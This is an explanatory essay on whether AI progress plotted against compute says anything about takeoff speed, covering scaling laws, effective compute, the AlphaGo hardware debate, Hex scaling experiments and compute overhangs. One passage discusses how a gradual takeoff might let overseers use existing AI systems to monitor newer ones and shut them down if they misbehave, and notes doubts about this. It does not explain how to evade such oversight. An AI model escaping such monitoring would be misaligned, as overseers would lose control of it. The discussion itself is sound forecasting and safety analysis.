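# Whether AI Progress Measured Against Compute Can Answer Questions About Takeoff

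## What a compute-normalized curve shows and what takeoff questions ask

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Forecasters care how long it will last because a short takeoff leaves researchers little time to study dangerous systems before more powerful ones replace them, and leaves governments little time to react. No takeoff has happened yet, so much of the evidence comes from the record of AI progress so far, and the shape of that record depends on the choice of horizontal axis. Researchers often get a smooth line when they plot performance against the computing power that went into each system, but plotting the same systems by date can show years of slow progress followed by a sudden jump.

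Progress can be smooth relative to computing power and still be sudden in time. Suppose a laboratory doubles the computing power behind its models every year for five years, then multiplies it by a thousand in the sixth. If performance depends smoothly on computing power, the sixth model will fall on the line extrapolated from the first five when performance is plotted against computing power, but will appear as a jump when it is plotted against time.

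Something like this happened in late 2015. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected figures for 123 milestone systems and found that the computing power used to train them had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Then large companies began to train systems two to three orders of magnitude above that trend, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo. At a six-month doubling time, two to three orders of magnitude is between three and five years of growth arriving at once. (The dividing line is partly a judgement call, and Sevilla and colleagues are not confident in the distinction between large-scale and ordinary systems.)

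A more recent case is still in dispute. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which included the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model, one that has learned only to predict text, predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the losses by release date and fitted two straight segments to them. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. A forum user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up within months by applying two years of accumulated research and computing power that was already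 available. If so, the line that bends sharply when loss is plotted by date could continue straight when it is plotted by computing power. gw offers this as the hypothesis to beat, not as definitely true.

A *compute-normalized curve* plots performance against the compute used, or compares systems at equal compute. A *calendar-time curve* plots the best performance achieved against the date. Some people take a smooth compute-normalized curve as evidence that takeoff will be gradual. Others consider it irrelevant because they care about how fast abilities arrive in calendar time and what a determined actor can do with them. The two groups disagree about what the first curve lets us infer about the second.

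### Compute and scaling laws

Compute is measured in arithmetic operations, and AI developers use it in several ways. *Training compute* is the number of operations they use to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training a standard language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Two of the six are used to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

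*Inference compute* is the compute a finished model uses to produce its answers. A model that works longer on each question can score higher with no change in its training compute, so its point moves straight up on a plot of score against training compute. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, dates an acceleration in capabilities to the months when developers scaled up inference compute, though one of the metrics it checked showed no acceleration. In the same months, developers also relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and released models that write out their reasoning. Because these changes came together, the timing alone cannot separate their effects.

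*Experiment compute* is the compute researchers use to try out new methods. The usual plots don't show it on either axis, yet it may limit how quickly methods improve. This possible limit comes up whenever people consider AI systems doing the research.

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates loss to the resources behind a model. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, when the developer picks the best model size for the budget and has enough data,

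$$L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $C$ is training compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The plain reading is that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by 21%. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, which is a remarkable range for so short a formula.

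It has limits. The constant 3.1 × 10⁸ depends on how the developer splits text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. Kaplan and colleagues also note that the line must flatten before the loss reaches zero, and later versions add a floor $E$ that no amount of compute gets below:

$$L(C) = E + K C^{-\kappa}$$

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that slopes differ between experimental regimes and treats the scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. For takeoff, the more important limit is that the formula does not include time. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, calls the classical law static because it can be used to calculate how much compute a given loss requires, but not when anyone will have that much.

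### Speed, continuity and predictability

People who argue about takeoff often mean different things by the term, a problem that motivated the forum essay *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. They conflate at least three properties.

Takeoff speed is measured by the calendar time between two levels of AI, so a claim about it must specify those levels. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* measures from the point where AI could automate a fifth of the economy's tasks to the point where it could automate all of them, and treats the period from there to superintelligence separately. It also distinguishes how fast AI improves from how fast its impact on the world grows, since deployment can lag. Other writers use economic milestones. For example, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff by how fast world output doubles.

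Progress is continuous when it makes no large jump above the earlier trend. A jump is naturally measured in years of progress at the old rate. If a benchmark has been rising by 2 points a year and a new system beats the expected score by 10, the discontinuity is five years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* applies the term "discontinuity" only to breaks in a trend that was already under way. Every measure that starts at zero has to rise above zero at some point, and counting those first rises would make discontinuities look common. Under the narrower definition, AI Impacts found that large discontinuities have been rare.

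Progress is predictable if people could have said in advance where the curve would go. Either predictability or continuity can occur without the other. If a company announces that its next training run will use a hundred times the usual compute, outsiders can use a good scaling law to forecast a loss well below the old calendar trend, so the jump is large but expected. OpenAI's loss record is closer to the opposite case. In Cotra and Denain's fit, the slope changes but the level doesn't jump, and anyone who had extended the 2022–2025 slope into 2026 would have been wrong about the rate by a factor of seven.

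Speed and continuity are also separate properties, though the field's habit of saying "slow" to mean "continuous" has obscured this. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that a smooth takeoff may well take less time than an abrupt one. If useful AI arrives in many small steps, each step can help build the next, whereas in the abrupt scenario nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until late. A commenter on the essay supposes that early transformative AI needs 3 × 10³³ operations of training and superintelligence needs 10³⁴. The curve between them is perfectly smooth, but a developer whose compute grows fourfold per year would cross it in under eleven months.

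### Taking the calendar curve apart

A little algebra shows where the calendar gets in. Let $C$ be training compute and let $A$ be *algorithmic efficiency*: how much performance a method gets from a given amount of compute, relative to some reference method. If a new method does with one unit of compute what the reference method does with three, then $A = 3$. The product of the two is *effective compute*. Since performance tends to respond to multiplication of resources, it is convenient to work in logarithms and write a score $s$ as

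$$s = f(\log C + \log A)$$

The function $f$ describes how the score responds to effective compute. Differentiating with respect to time gives

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = f' \times \left(\frac{d \log C}{dt} + \frac{d \log A}{dt}\right)$$

The speed of progress is the steepness of the curve multiplied by the sum of the growth rates of $A$ and $C$. When researchers train a family of models with one method and plot performance against compute, they hold $A$ fixed and trace out $f$. A smooth result therefore describes only $f$, because the plot doesn't show how fast $A$ or $C$ grows over time. The growth of $C$ depends on budgets and the supply of chips, and the growth of $A$ depends on researchers, their experiments and, increasingly, AI systems. A sudden jump in $C$ would make $s$ jump too, even if the curve is gentle.

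Lu's extension of the scaling law illustrates the same point. Lu keeps the law relating loss to compute fixed, with exponent $\kappa = 0.063$, assumes a constant annual energy budget, and varies only how often efficiency doubles. Efficiency here means compute per unit of energy, which rises with better chips, number formats, architectures and software. If efficiency never improves, Lu's formula leaves 86% of the original reducible loss (the part above the floor) after ten years. If it doubles every two years, 75% remains, and if it doubles every 16 months, 69% remains.

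The growth rates need not be constant or independent of the score. The compute-centric slides describe loops in which better AI automates more tasks, which attracts investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, and this leads to better AI. Under such a loop, the right-hand side of the equation grows as $s$ grows, even if $f$ is smooth.

Treating $A$ as one number is a simplification, and sometimes a serious one. The number combines gains from better training data and better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 at a small, fixed budget and credited data with the larger share of the gains. A worse problem is that some methods help more as compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to such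 scale-dependent improvements. For these, $A$ is itself a function of $C$, so the two growth rates in the equation are no longer separate and cannot simply be added. The decomposition is still useful for accounting, provided that a gain measured at one scale is not assumed to hold at every scale.

There is one more step, from the score to an ability that matters. If an ability $a$ depends on the score through some function $g$, so that $a = g(s)$, then its speed is

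$$\frac{da}{dt} = g' \times f' \times \left(\frac{d \log C}{dt} + \frac{d \log A}{dt}\right)$$

and $g$ can be steep where $f$ is straight. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, supply a good illustration. They fitted a single capability number to 179 models across 38 benchmarks, assuming nothing about dates or compute. In their framework a model's result on any one benchmark is an S-shaped function of its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Take an invented benchmark with a slope of 5 on their scale: a model half a unit below its difficulty scores 8%, and a model half a unit above scores 92%. Frontier capability was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so the benchmark would go from nearly hopeless to nearly solved in under two years, while the underlying index climbed in a straight line.

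Whether progress looks steady or explosive also depends on the quantity being measured. Ho and colleagues mapped their index to the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The same straight line on the index then corresponds to task length growing by a factor of about 7.6 every year. The index cannot determine which of the two quantities matters more.

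The last step is even weaker for pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss a good predictor of a model's strength after pretraining, but loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all the progress from 2023 to late 2025 to later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

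### One curve, three calendars

As a simple example, suppose $f$ is smooth, with the score rising by exactly 1 point for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The table gives the one-year gain under different assumptions about the two growth rates.

| Year | Compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 4× | 3× | 12× | 1.08 |
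| Spending surge | 100× | 3× | 300× | 2.48 |
| Research surge | unchanged | 30× | 30× | 1.48 |

Each entry in the last column is the base-10 logarithm of the entry to its left. The ordinary year is close to the historical record, for which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites estimates of 4.1-fold annual growth for compute and 2.83-fold for algorithms. The other two years are hypothetical and were chosen to show the range.

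An observer with only the effective-compute plot would see one straight line and could not tell the years apart, even though progress per calendar year differs considerably. The spending surge delivers 2.3 ordinary years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of 1.3 years at the old rate. The research surge puts progress 0.4 years ahead of trend with no extra training compute.

That last case shows that "performance against compute" is ambiguous. The research surge lies on the line when performance is plotted against effective compute, but it is a vertical jump when plotted against raw training compute, because the score rose while training compute stayed fixed. In the ordinary year, the score rises 1.08 points while training compute grows fourfold. On the raw-compute plot, that is 1.8 points per tenfold increase, nearly double the true slope, because it includes the gain from better algorithms.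 A chart of historical systems against training compute therefore mixes $f$ with the growth of $A$, since each system was built with the methods of its day, and isolating $f$ requires models that share a method.

The compute-centric slides do the same kind of calculation with real estimates instead of invented ones. They take the gap in effective compute between AI that can automate 20% of tasks and AI that can automate all of them, and divide it by how fast developers will cross it. The median guess is a gap of about 3.5 orders of magnitude, crossed at 1.3 orders a year, which takes roughly three years. An aggressive guess of 1 order of magnitude at 2 a year gives six months, and a conservative guess of 8 orders at half an order a year gives 16 years. The slides assume that AI capabilities improve continuously, and this assumption holds in both the six-month and 16-year cases.

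## The argument over AlphaGo: does it matter that a jump was bought with hardware?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid and try to surround territory. Computers played it poorly for decades. In October 2015 AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil and became the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, whom many consider the best player of all time, by four games to one.

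People who expect a sudden takeoff have cited AlphaGo as evidence. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* names Yudkowsky among them and quotes the core of the argument, which is that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI techniques yet broke the trend in Go-playing strength. If so, small technical steps can produce a large jump in ability.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage objected in 2016 that AlphaGo was being compared with Go programs that had run on far less hardware. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, so it was unclear how much it improved on earlier programs at equal hardware. Brundage still called the win impressive, but he thought the difference in hardware should make it look at least slightly less sudden. In 2019, commenters took up his argument under *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, a forum post defending the view that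 AI progress will stay close to its earlier trend.

### Adjusting a rating for hardware

Researchers usually measure playing strength in Elo, a rating system in which a fixed difference between two players means a fixed chance of winning. A player rated $\Delta$ points above an opponent should win a fraction

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

of their games, so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. To compare two programs at equal hardware, one estimates how many Elo points a tenfold increase in compute is worth, calls that number $\beta$, and subtracts:

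$$\text{gain at equal hardware} = \Delta R - \beta \log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{old}}}$$

where $\Delta R$ is the observed gain in rating and $C$ is the compute each program used.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) estimate $\beta$ in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. Using 104 records of Go programs playing against humans since 1990, they found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more Elo points. The figure for chess, based on 31 programs, was almost the same, at 242. But computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess and only 49% in Go, where individual programs were typically about 400 points off the fitted line.

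computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* records that an event in November 2014 used two-core laptops, and that AlphaGo played Fan Hui eleven months later on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. As a crude estimate, ignoring the GPUs and counting each CPU as one core gives a 600-fold increase in cores, worth about 680 Elo at Thompson and colleagues' rate. The estimate would be higher if it included the GPUs, and lower if it compared AlphaGo with an earlier program that ran on better hardware than a laptop.

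Like any fit to historical systems, this procedure attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to hardware. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by pointing out that engineers in these fields run experiments in which more compute improves results. Those experiments show that compute helps, but not that it accounts for all 246 points.

The other problem is that $\beta$ depends on the program. According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, because the programs had no good way to use them, whereas chess programs of the same period could search deeper. Then in 2006 programmers adopted UCT, a search method that they could easily split across many processors, and more hardware began to improve play again. A 2005 program given AlphaGo's 1,202 CPUs might have gained almost nothing, while AlphaGo gained a lot from them. There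 is therefore no single correct figure for hardware's share of the jump, because the figure depends on which program gets the hardware in the comparison.

Hardware sometimes accounts for nearly all of a jump. *Performance Trends in AI* (Constantin, 2017) matches a 2008 jump in the ratings of the best chess engines to a jump in hardware. The engine involved, Rybka, used conventional tree search and no deep learning. AI Impacts illustrates its definition of a discontinuity with what looks like the same jump, which it dates to 2007 and puts at a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate. If these are the same event, someone looking for breakthroughs in chess programming could have mistaken what was largely a hardware change for a five-year advance in software.

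### Christiano's accounting

The most detailed attempt to do this for Go comes from a September 2021 chat in which Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI would arrive with a jump. Christiano did the calculations during the chat and asked anyone who knew the field better to correct him, so his figures are rough.

He first measured progress in stones, where one stone is the handicap that evens out a game between players one amateur grade apart. He estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and that the best of them had reached the fourth or fifth amateur grade by 2012. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than those 2012 programs, and he attributed one of those stones to greater compute during play. That is roughly where the old trend would have led, so he saw no great discontinuity in a program reaching the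 level of the best humans around 2016.

He was more impressed by how far DeepMind went past that level. AlphaZero, a successor that learned only by playing against itself, gained about eight more stones. He estimated that this gain was seven to ten stones ahead of trend, attributed about three of those to compute, and concluded that it came five or six years ahead of schedule. The ratings he used come from DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, a close relative of AlphaZero.

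Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a unit and asked for Elo. Christiano redid the estimate, and the table lays out the steps.

| | Elo | Years at 200 Elo a year |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's lead over the 2012 system | 3,200 | 16 |
| Gain the old trend would have given by 2017 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Ahead of schedule | 2,200 | 11 |
| Share due to hardware used during play | at least 400 | at least 2 |
| Left after the hardware adjustment | at most 1,800 | at most 9 |

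He added that a program's games against versions of itself tend to exaggerate rating differences at the top of the scale, which brought his estimate to seven to nine years. In a later edit he gave ten as his best guess. That is above the range his adjustments gave, and he didn't show how he reached it.

Christiano roughly doubled his answer without making any large change to his assumptions. In the second version, he puts the total gap at almost 14 stones, using his conversion rate of 230 Elo per stone, compared with 12 or 13 in the first. He also assumes slightly slower earlier progress and deducts less for hardware. These choices are all reasonable, but they change the estimate so much that it should be quoted with wide margins.

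The choice of baseline matters even more than the deduction for hardware. Thompson and colleagues find that Go programs gained an average of 84 Elo a year from the 1970s onward, well under half of Christiano's 200. On that baseline, AlphaZero's 3,200 points amount to 38 years of progress, and it arrived 33 years early. Changing the baseline therefore shifts the result by more than twenty years, while Christiano's deduction for hardware shifts it by two. The comparison is loose, since Thompson and colleagues include slow early decades in their average and convert grades to Elo in their own way. But it shows how much the result depends on who draws the trend line, which AI Impacts openly says is a matter of judgement.

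On his numbers, hardware used during play explains only a minor part of AlphaZero's lead, which weakens the case for dismissing the result as a big computer beating small ones. But the deduction covers only compute used during games, and DeepMind also used a great deal in training, so it doesn't settle how much of the gain came from hardware overall. Christiano himself said that DeepMind got from the Fan Hui version to superhuman play with radically more compute than earlier projects had used, and with fairly predictable scaling, but he didn't separately estimate how much the training compute contributed.

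### Measures chosen afterwards

Yudkowsky's complaint about stones was part of a wider worry that anyone looking back at a surprising event can try one measure after another until the event fits a trend line, and then call it predictable. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, Yudkowsky thinks progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know what to plot, even if it did not look gradual at the time by the measures people cared about.

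He had reason to ask about stones. On computer-go.info's graph, one professional grade counts as a third of a stone, so the whole range from the lowest professional grade to the highest spans less than three stones. If the Elo gap between those players is wide, a graph in stones compresses the most dramatic part of AlphaGo's rise. Christiano answered that he was using "stone" as a name for a fixed Elo difference, and that the Go graph he had posted dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, so nobody had drawn it to make AlphaGo look ordinary. That is a fair defence of the graph, but it doesn't cover the later choice of how much to deduct for compute.

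Yudkowsky then offered the atomic bomb as a test. Hiroshima was an enormous jump in destruction per bomb. But he suggested that nuclear weapons could be made to fit the existing trend by measuring destruction per unit of spending across the whole weapons industry, in which case someone looking at the smooth curve would miss the jump.

Christiano accepted that the atomic bomb was closer to a jump than almost any other technology, but disputed how big the jump was. The Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars. After a few more years and a few tens of billions more, he said, the bomb would have been a significant improvement in destruction per dollar, though not an insane one. He also thought it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

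Both men could be right, because the measures are useful for different purposes. A general dividing a budget between bombers and bombs needs to know destruction per dollar, while someone living in a city within range needs to know what a single aircraft can carry. It would be a mistake to treat an ordinary figure for destruction per dollar as reassurance about what one aircraft can carry. Similarly, AlphaGo's Elo at equal hardware is useful to a developer choosing between methods, but it matters little to Lee Sedol, who played AlphaGo on the hardware it actually used.

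### The same question under controlled conditions

One way to guard against hindsight is to fix the measure first and then predict results that were not used in the fit. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this with Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Hex has simple rules and can be played on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the problem's difficulty as well as the amount of compute.

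He trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by having them play one another, with 1,024 games per pair and roughly 700 million games in total. He anchored the scale using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and set perfect play at zero Elo.

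For each board size Jones took the best rating achieved at each level of training compute. The resulting curves all have the same shape: flat at the level of random play, then a straight climb against the logarithm of compute, then flat again at perfect play. On the climb, his fitted rating is approximately

$$R = 510 \log_{10} C - 430\,b - 4400$$

where $C$ is the number of operations used in training and $b$ is the length of the board's side. Ten times the compute buys about 500 Elo. Each extra row costs 430, which takes about seven times the compute to make up. A player with twice the opponent's compute wins around two thirds of the time. (The fitted slope gives 71%.) Jones points out that this resembles a very simple contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. He treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds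 it in other games.

Jones found that curves fitted only to small boards predicted the curves for larger boards well, and that the error shrank exponentially as he added board sizes to the fit. He had wondered whether performance would spike at some level of compute, which might have meant that a model had learned a key insight. He found no spikes, though he warns that Hex's simple rules may be part of the reason.

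Every model in these experiments uses the same algorithm, so the slope measures the effect of compute alone, which the historical record of Go can't isolate. The experiments support Brundage's premise that a sudden increase in hardware can produce a sudden and calculable increase in strength. They have no bearing on the rest of AlphaGo's jump, which came from combining neural networks with search, because Jones used that combination from the start.

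Jones also found that training compute can substitute for compute used in play. Each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold reduction in compute during games at the same strength, until the program was barely searching at all. A comparison "at equal hardware" therefore has to match both training and playing compute. If a developer trains a program on a thousand machines and then runs it on a laptop for a match, an observer who compares only the hardware used in the match will credit the algorithm with strength that came from the thousand machines. Nobody kept the records needed to make a proper comparison for the Go programs before AlphaGo.

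The Hex curves are smooth, but a program can still improve very quickly. On a 9×9 board, Jones's code goes from random moves to near-perfect play in a little under three hours on one consumer graphics card.

### The case for ignoring the adjustment

Suppose Brundage was right and a fair comparison would shrink AlphaGo's jump considerably. Some people would answer that this is beside the point. Their argument has two strands, which are worth separating because the replies to them differ. The calendar strand goes as follows:

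1. Whether people can handle a new AI ability depends on how much time they have between the first warning and the point at which it becomes dangerous.
2. Governments, companies and researchers react over months and years. The number of operations a developer used doesn't make them react faster.
3. A smooth curve against compute is compatible with any amount of time.
4. So a smooth curve against compute is no evidence that people will have time to react.

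The actor strand starts from ability instead of time:

1. What AI can do to the world depends on the strongest system anyone builds.
2. Someone who wants an ability badly enough will pay for it, however inefficient the method.
3. Dividing by compute removes exactly the contribution that such a person makes by paying.
4. So performance at equal compute can look unremarkable while the strongest system pulls far ahead.

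Yudkowsky offered some support for premise 2 of the calendar strand. He noted that he had read about the Chinese property company Evergrande several weeks before markets fell sharply over it, and that markets were also late to price in Covid. Traders have strong incentives to react early and few obstacles to doing so. If they are late, he saw little reason to expect the wider economy to respond to AI early and smoothly. He picked these few examples himself, but it would be surprising if legislatures reacted faster than stock markets.

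*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* rejects the first premise. Its author thinks clock time matters less than whether a single project breaks from the trend and gains abilities far beyond those of every earlier project. If each system is only slightly better than the last, developers can use existing systems to monitor the new one and shut it down if it misbehaves. On this view, a takeoff could be quick and still manageable, because the overseers improve as fast as the systems they oversee.

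This works only as long as AI systems reliably do the overseeing. People still have to notice failures, agree on what went wrong and change the rules, and a commenter on the post doubted that they could always do so within the year a problem arose. The post's test is whether one project has become much more capable than all the others, not whether it performs better at equal compute, so a project can meet it by buying hardware. When a commenter brought up AlphaGo, the reply was that it did seem to be a discontinuity, probably because DeepMind had invested far more money in Go than anyone else. This explains the jump by the spending but still counts it as a discontinuity.

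Both strands are sound as far as they go. Someone who wants to know how strong Go programs were in March 2016, or how much warning the Go world had, doesn't need to adjust for hardware. But the questions about takeoff concern future jumps, and for those it helps to know what caused earlier ones.

### What the cause of a jump is good for

If a gain came from hardware, the cost of repeating it is roughly known, because on a logarithmic curve the same gain requires multiplying the hardware by the same factor again. Going from a two-core laptop to 1,202 CPUs is a 600-fold increase that Google could easily afford. Another 600-fold increase would take more than 700,000 CPUs. A developer could arrange the first increase in an afternoon, but the second would be a major construction project and the third would be out of reach. There is no similar way to estimate the cost of another gain from a new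 method, which might cost nothing or never come.

In the thread under *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, a defender of continuity argues that AlphaGo is weak evidence about general AI because Go was a neglected problem, so one rich company could outspend everyone else many times over. Funding gaps should be much smaller for systems that make money, because competitors will already be spending heavily on them. Christiano similarly argues that innovations start small and can improve suddenly, but by the time they matter to the economy they have usually grown into industries, which progress more steadily. He thinks DeepMind could make so much progress at Go because very little had been invested in it.

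A commenter on the thread replied that general AI might be neglected too. In 2019 very few groups were explicitly aiming at it and DeepMind was by far the best funded, so if the goal was much nearer than people thought, the funding might look like Go's after all. The same commenter found this implausible overall, because capability would have to rise so sharply that nobody noticed until someone had already made the jump. Explaining a jump by hardware therefore doesn't favour continuity by itself. It shifts the question from algorithms to how far one developer could outspend the rest, or outspend its own previous effort.

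Knowing what caused a jump also helps to show who else could make it. In Patel's interview *Eric Jang* (2026), the AI researcher Eric Jang describes how KataGo, an open-source project from 2020, cut the compute needed to train a very strong Go program by a factor of 40. He adds that work that once took a team at DeepMind and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented compute, with language models writing the code. In 2016 so few organisations could have paid for AlphaGo that anyone worried about misuse of a Go program could have listed them. Ten years later, too many people could build one for such a list to be useful. The actor strand sets efficiency figures aside, but the gains they measure determine how quickly the set of capable actors grows.

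### Could anyone have seen it coming?

The remaining reply to the calendar strand is that if jumps come from large purchases of compute, and people can see the purchases, they can foresee the jumps. They would get their months of notice even though the curve of performance against time bends sharply.

Brundage thought people could have foreseen at least part of AlphaGo's gain, because the existing trend in Go came from small teams with modest hardware, and a large company could be expected to do better with more people, data and machines. He wrote that it was not obvious whether AlphaGo beat a trend adjusted for those resources, and that hardly anyone was modelling such trends carefully enough to tell. He recommended regular forecasts giving a range of outcomes for different levels of effort, data and hardware.

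The predictions Brundage collected are mixed. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program CrazyStone, had expected superhuman Go to take about another decade. Michael Bowling, whose group essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that it was at most five years away. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in program strength over time and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year off. His forecast is a surprise for both sides of the argument because it was nearly right without accounting for DeepMind's hardware. Brundage grants that the timing was partly lucky, since progress slowed after 2011 and Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the extrapolation in early 2015.

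The most telling evidence is Brundage's account of a gathering of game AI specialists about a year before the AlphaGo news, where people generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar organization could speed up progress in Go. So the experts already had an effort-adjusted forecast, which was to expect a jump if Google tried hard, but they didn't know whether Google was trying.

Outsiders had some clues. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Go programmers took up deep neural networks late that year. But computer-go.info, which followed the field closely enough to list individual matches and handicaps, could only date serious corporate sponsorship to early 2016, "and probably earlier but privately". DeepMind played Fan Hui in October 2015 and didn't announce the result until January, so for three months outsiders didn't know about the match, let alone the budget. And since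 Google already owned plenty of computers, DeepMind could assemble 280 GPUs without placing a noticeable order.

Issawiki asks whether DeepMind's researchers also saw a jump, or saw steady improvement from one version to the next. They may well have seen steady improvement. AlphaGo would then have been gradual for a few dozen people but still abrupt for everyone outside DeepMind, which is the group the calendar strand concerns.

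Even a project as enormous as the Manhattan Project would have been hard for an outsider to spot by watching total spending. By Christiano's estimate, it came to only a couple of percent of American munitions spending, and the government kept it secret. Purchases give good warning when they are large compared with what the buyer already owns and normally spends. AlphaGo's hardware was not, so the reply fails for AlphaGo. It is stronger for a developer who has to order new chips and build somewhere to put them.

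Christiano himself described how the Go pattern could make takeoff faster. He allowed that people might greatly increase their investment just as AI systems began to improve AI. If self-improvement turned out to be like playing Go, he said, the field could go within a few years from a few individuals to Google spending $10 billion. Yudkowsky replied that his own model didn't rule this out but didn't rely on it either. Such a surge would require investment to start far below what was possible, as it did in Go, where people were still running tournament programs on laptops as late as November 2014.

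## How fast compute can be scaled up

A smooth curve shows the score a developer can expect at each level of compute, so the speed of progress depends partly on how quickly the developer can increase compute. Buying more chips is usually slow, because someone has to make the chips, find power for them and build data centers to hold them. A developer that already has chips can move faster by giving a larger share of them to one training run, or by putting them to a new use that has so far received very little compute.

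### A larger run on the same chips

Suppose a laboratory uses 5% of its annual compute on its largest training run, and the rest on experiments, smaller models and serving customers. It can make that run ten times larger without buying more chips by raising the share to 50%. It can't do this again, because a second tenfold increase would take five times its annual compute.

The table assumes that the laboratory's total compute grows fourfold a year, roughly as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, and that the laboratory raises the share in year 2.

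| Year | Annual compute | Largest run at a constant 5% | Largest run if the share rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 400 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 80 | 800 |
| 4 | 6,400 | 320 | 3,200 |

The largest training run grows fortyfold in year 2 and then goes back to growing fourfold a year, so each later run is ten times larger than it would otherwise have been. At the ordinary rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so the laboratory gets its later models about 20 months earlier.

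This would also disrupt the company's other work, because half a year's compute is equivalent to using every chip in the company for six months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. A laboratory with the same split could reach 50% only by stopping its experiments for a year or turning customers away. Since it finds better algorithms through experiments, stopping them would sacrifice growth in algorithmic efficiency for growth in compute. That could be worth it if a rival were close behind, but a company seems unlikely to do it routinely.

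Developers also have little financial reason to skip intermediate steps. A developer planning a training run 10,000 times larger than its last can first try one 100 times larger, which adds only 1% to the cost. So an intermediate system would probably exist, though perhaps only for a few weeks and only inside the company.

A *compute overhang* is compute that already exists and could quickly be redirected to a larger training run or a better method. gw explains OpenAI's 2026 loss record by an overhang of this kind. Much of this compute belongs to companies other than the frontier labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran things like recommender systems, image generators and smaller language models. OpenAI had the equivalent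 of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, out of a world total equivalent to roughly 16 million.

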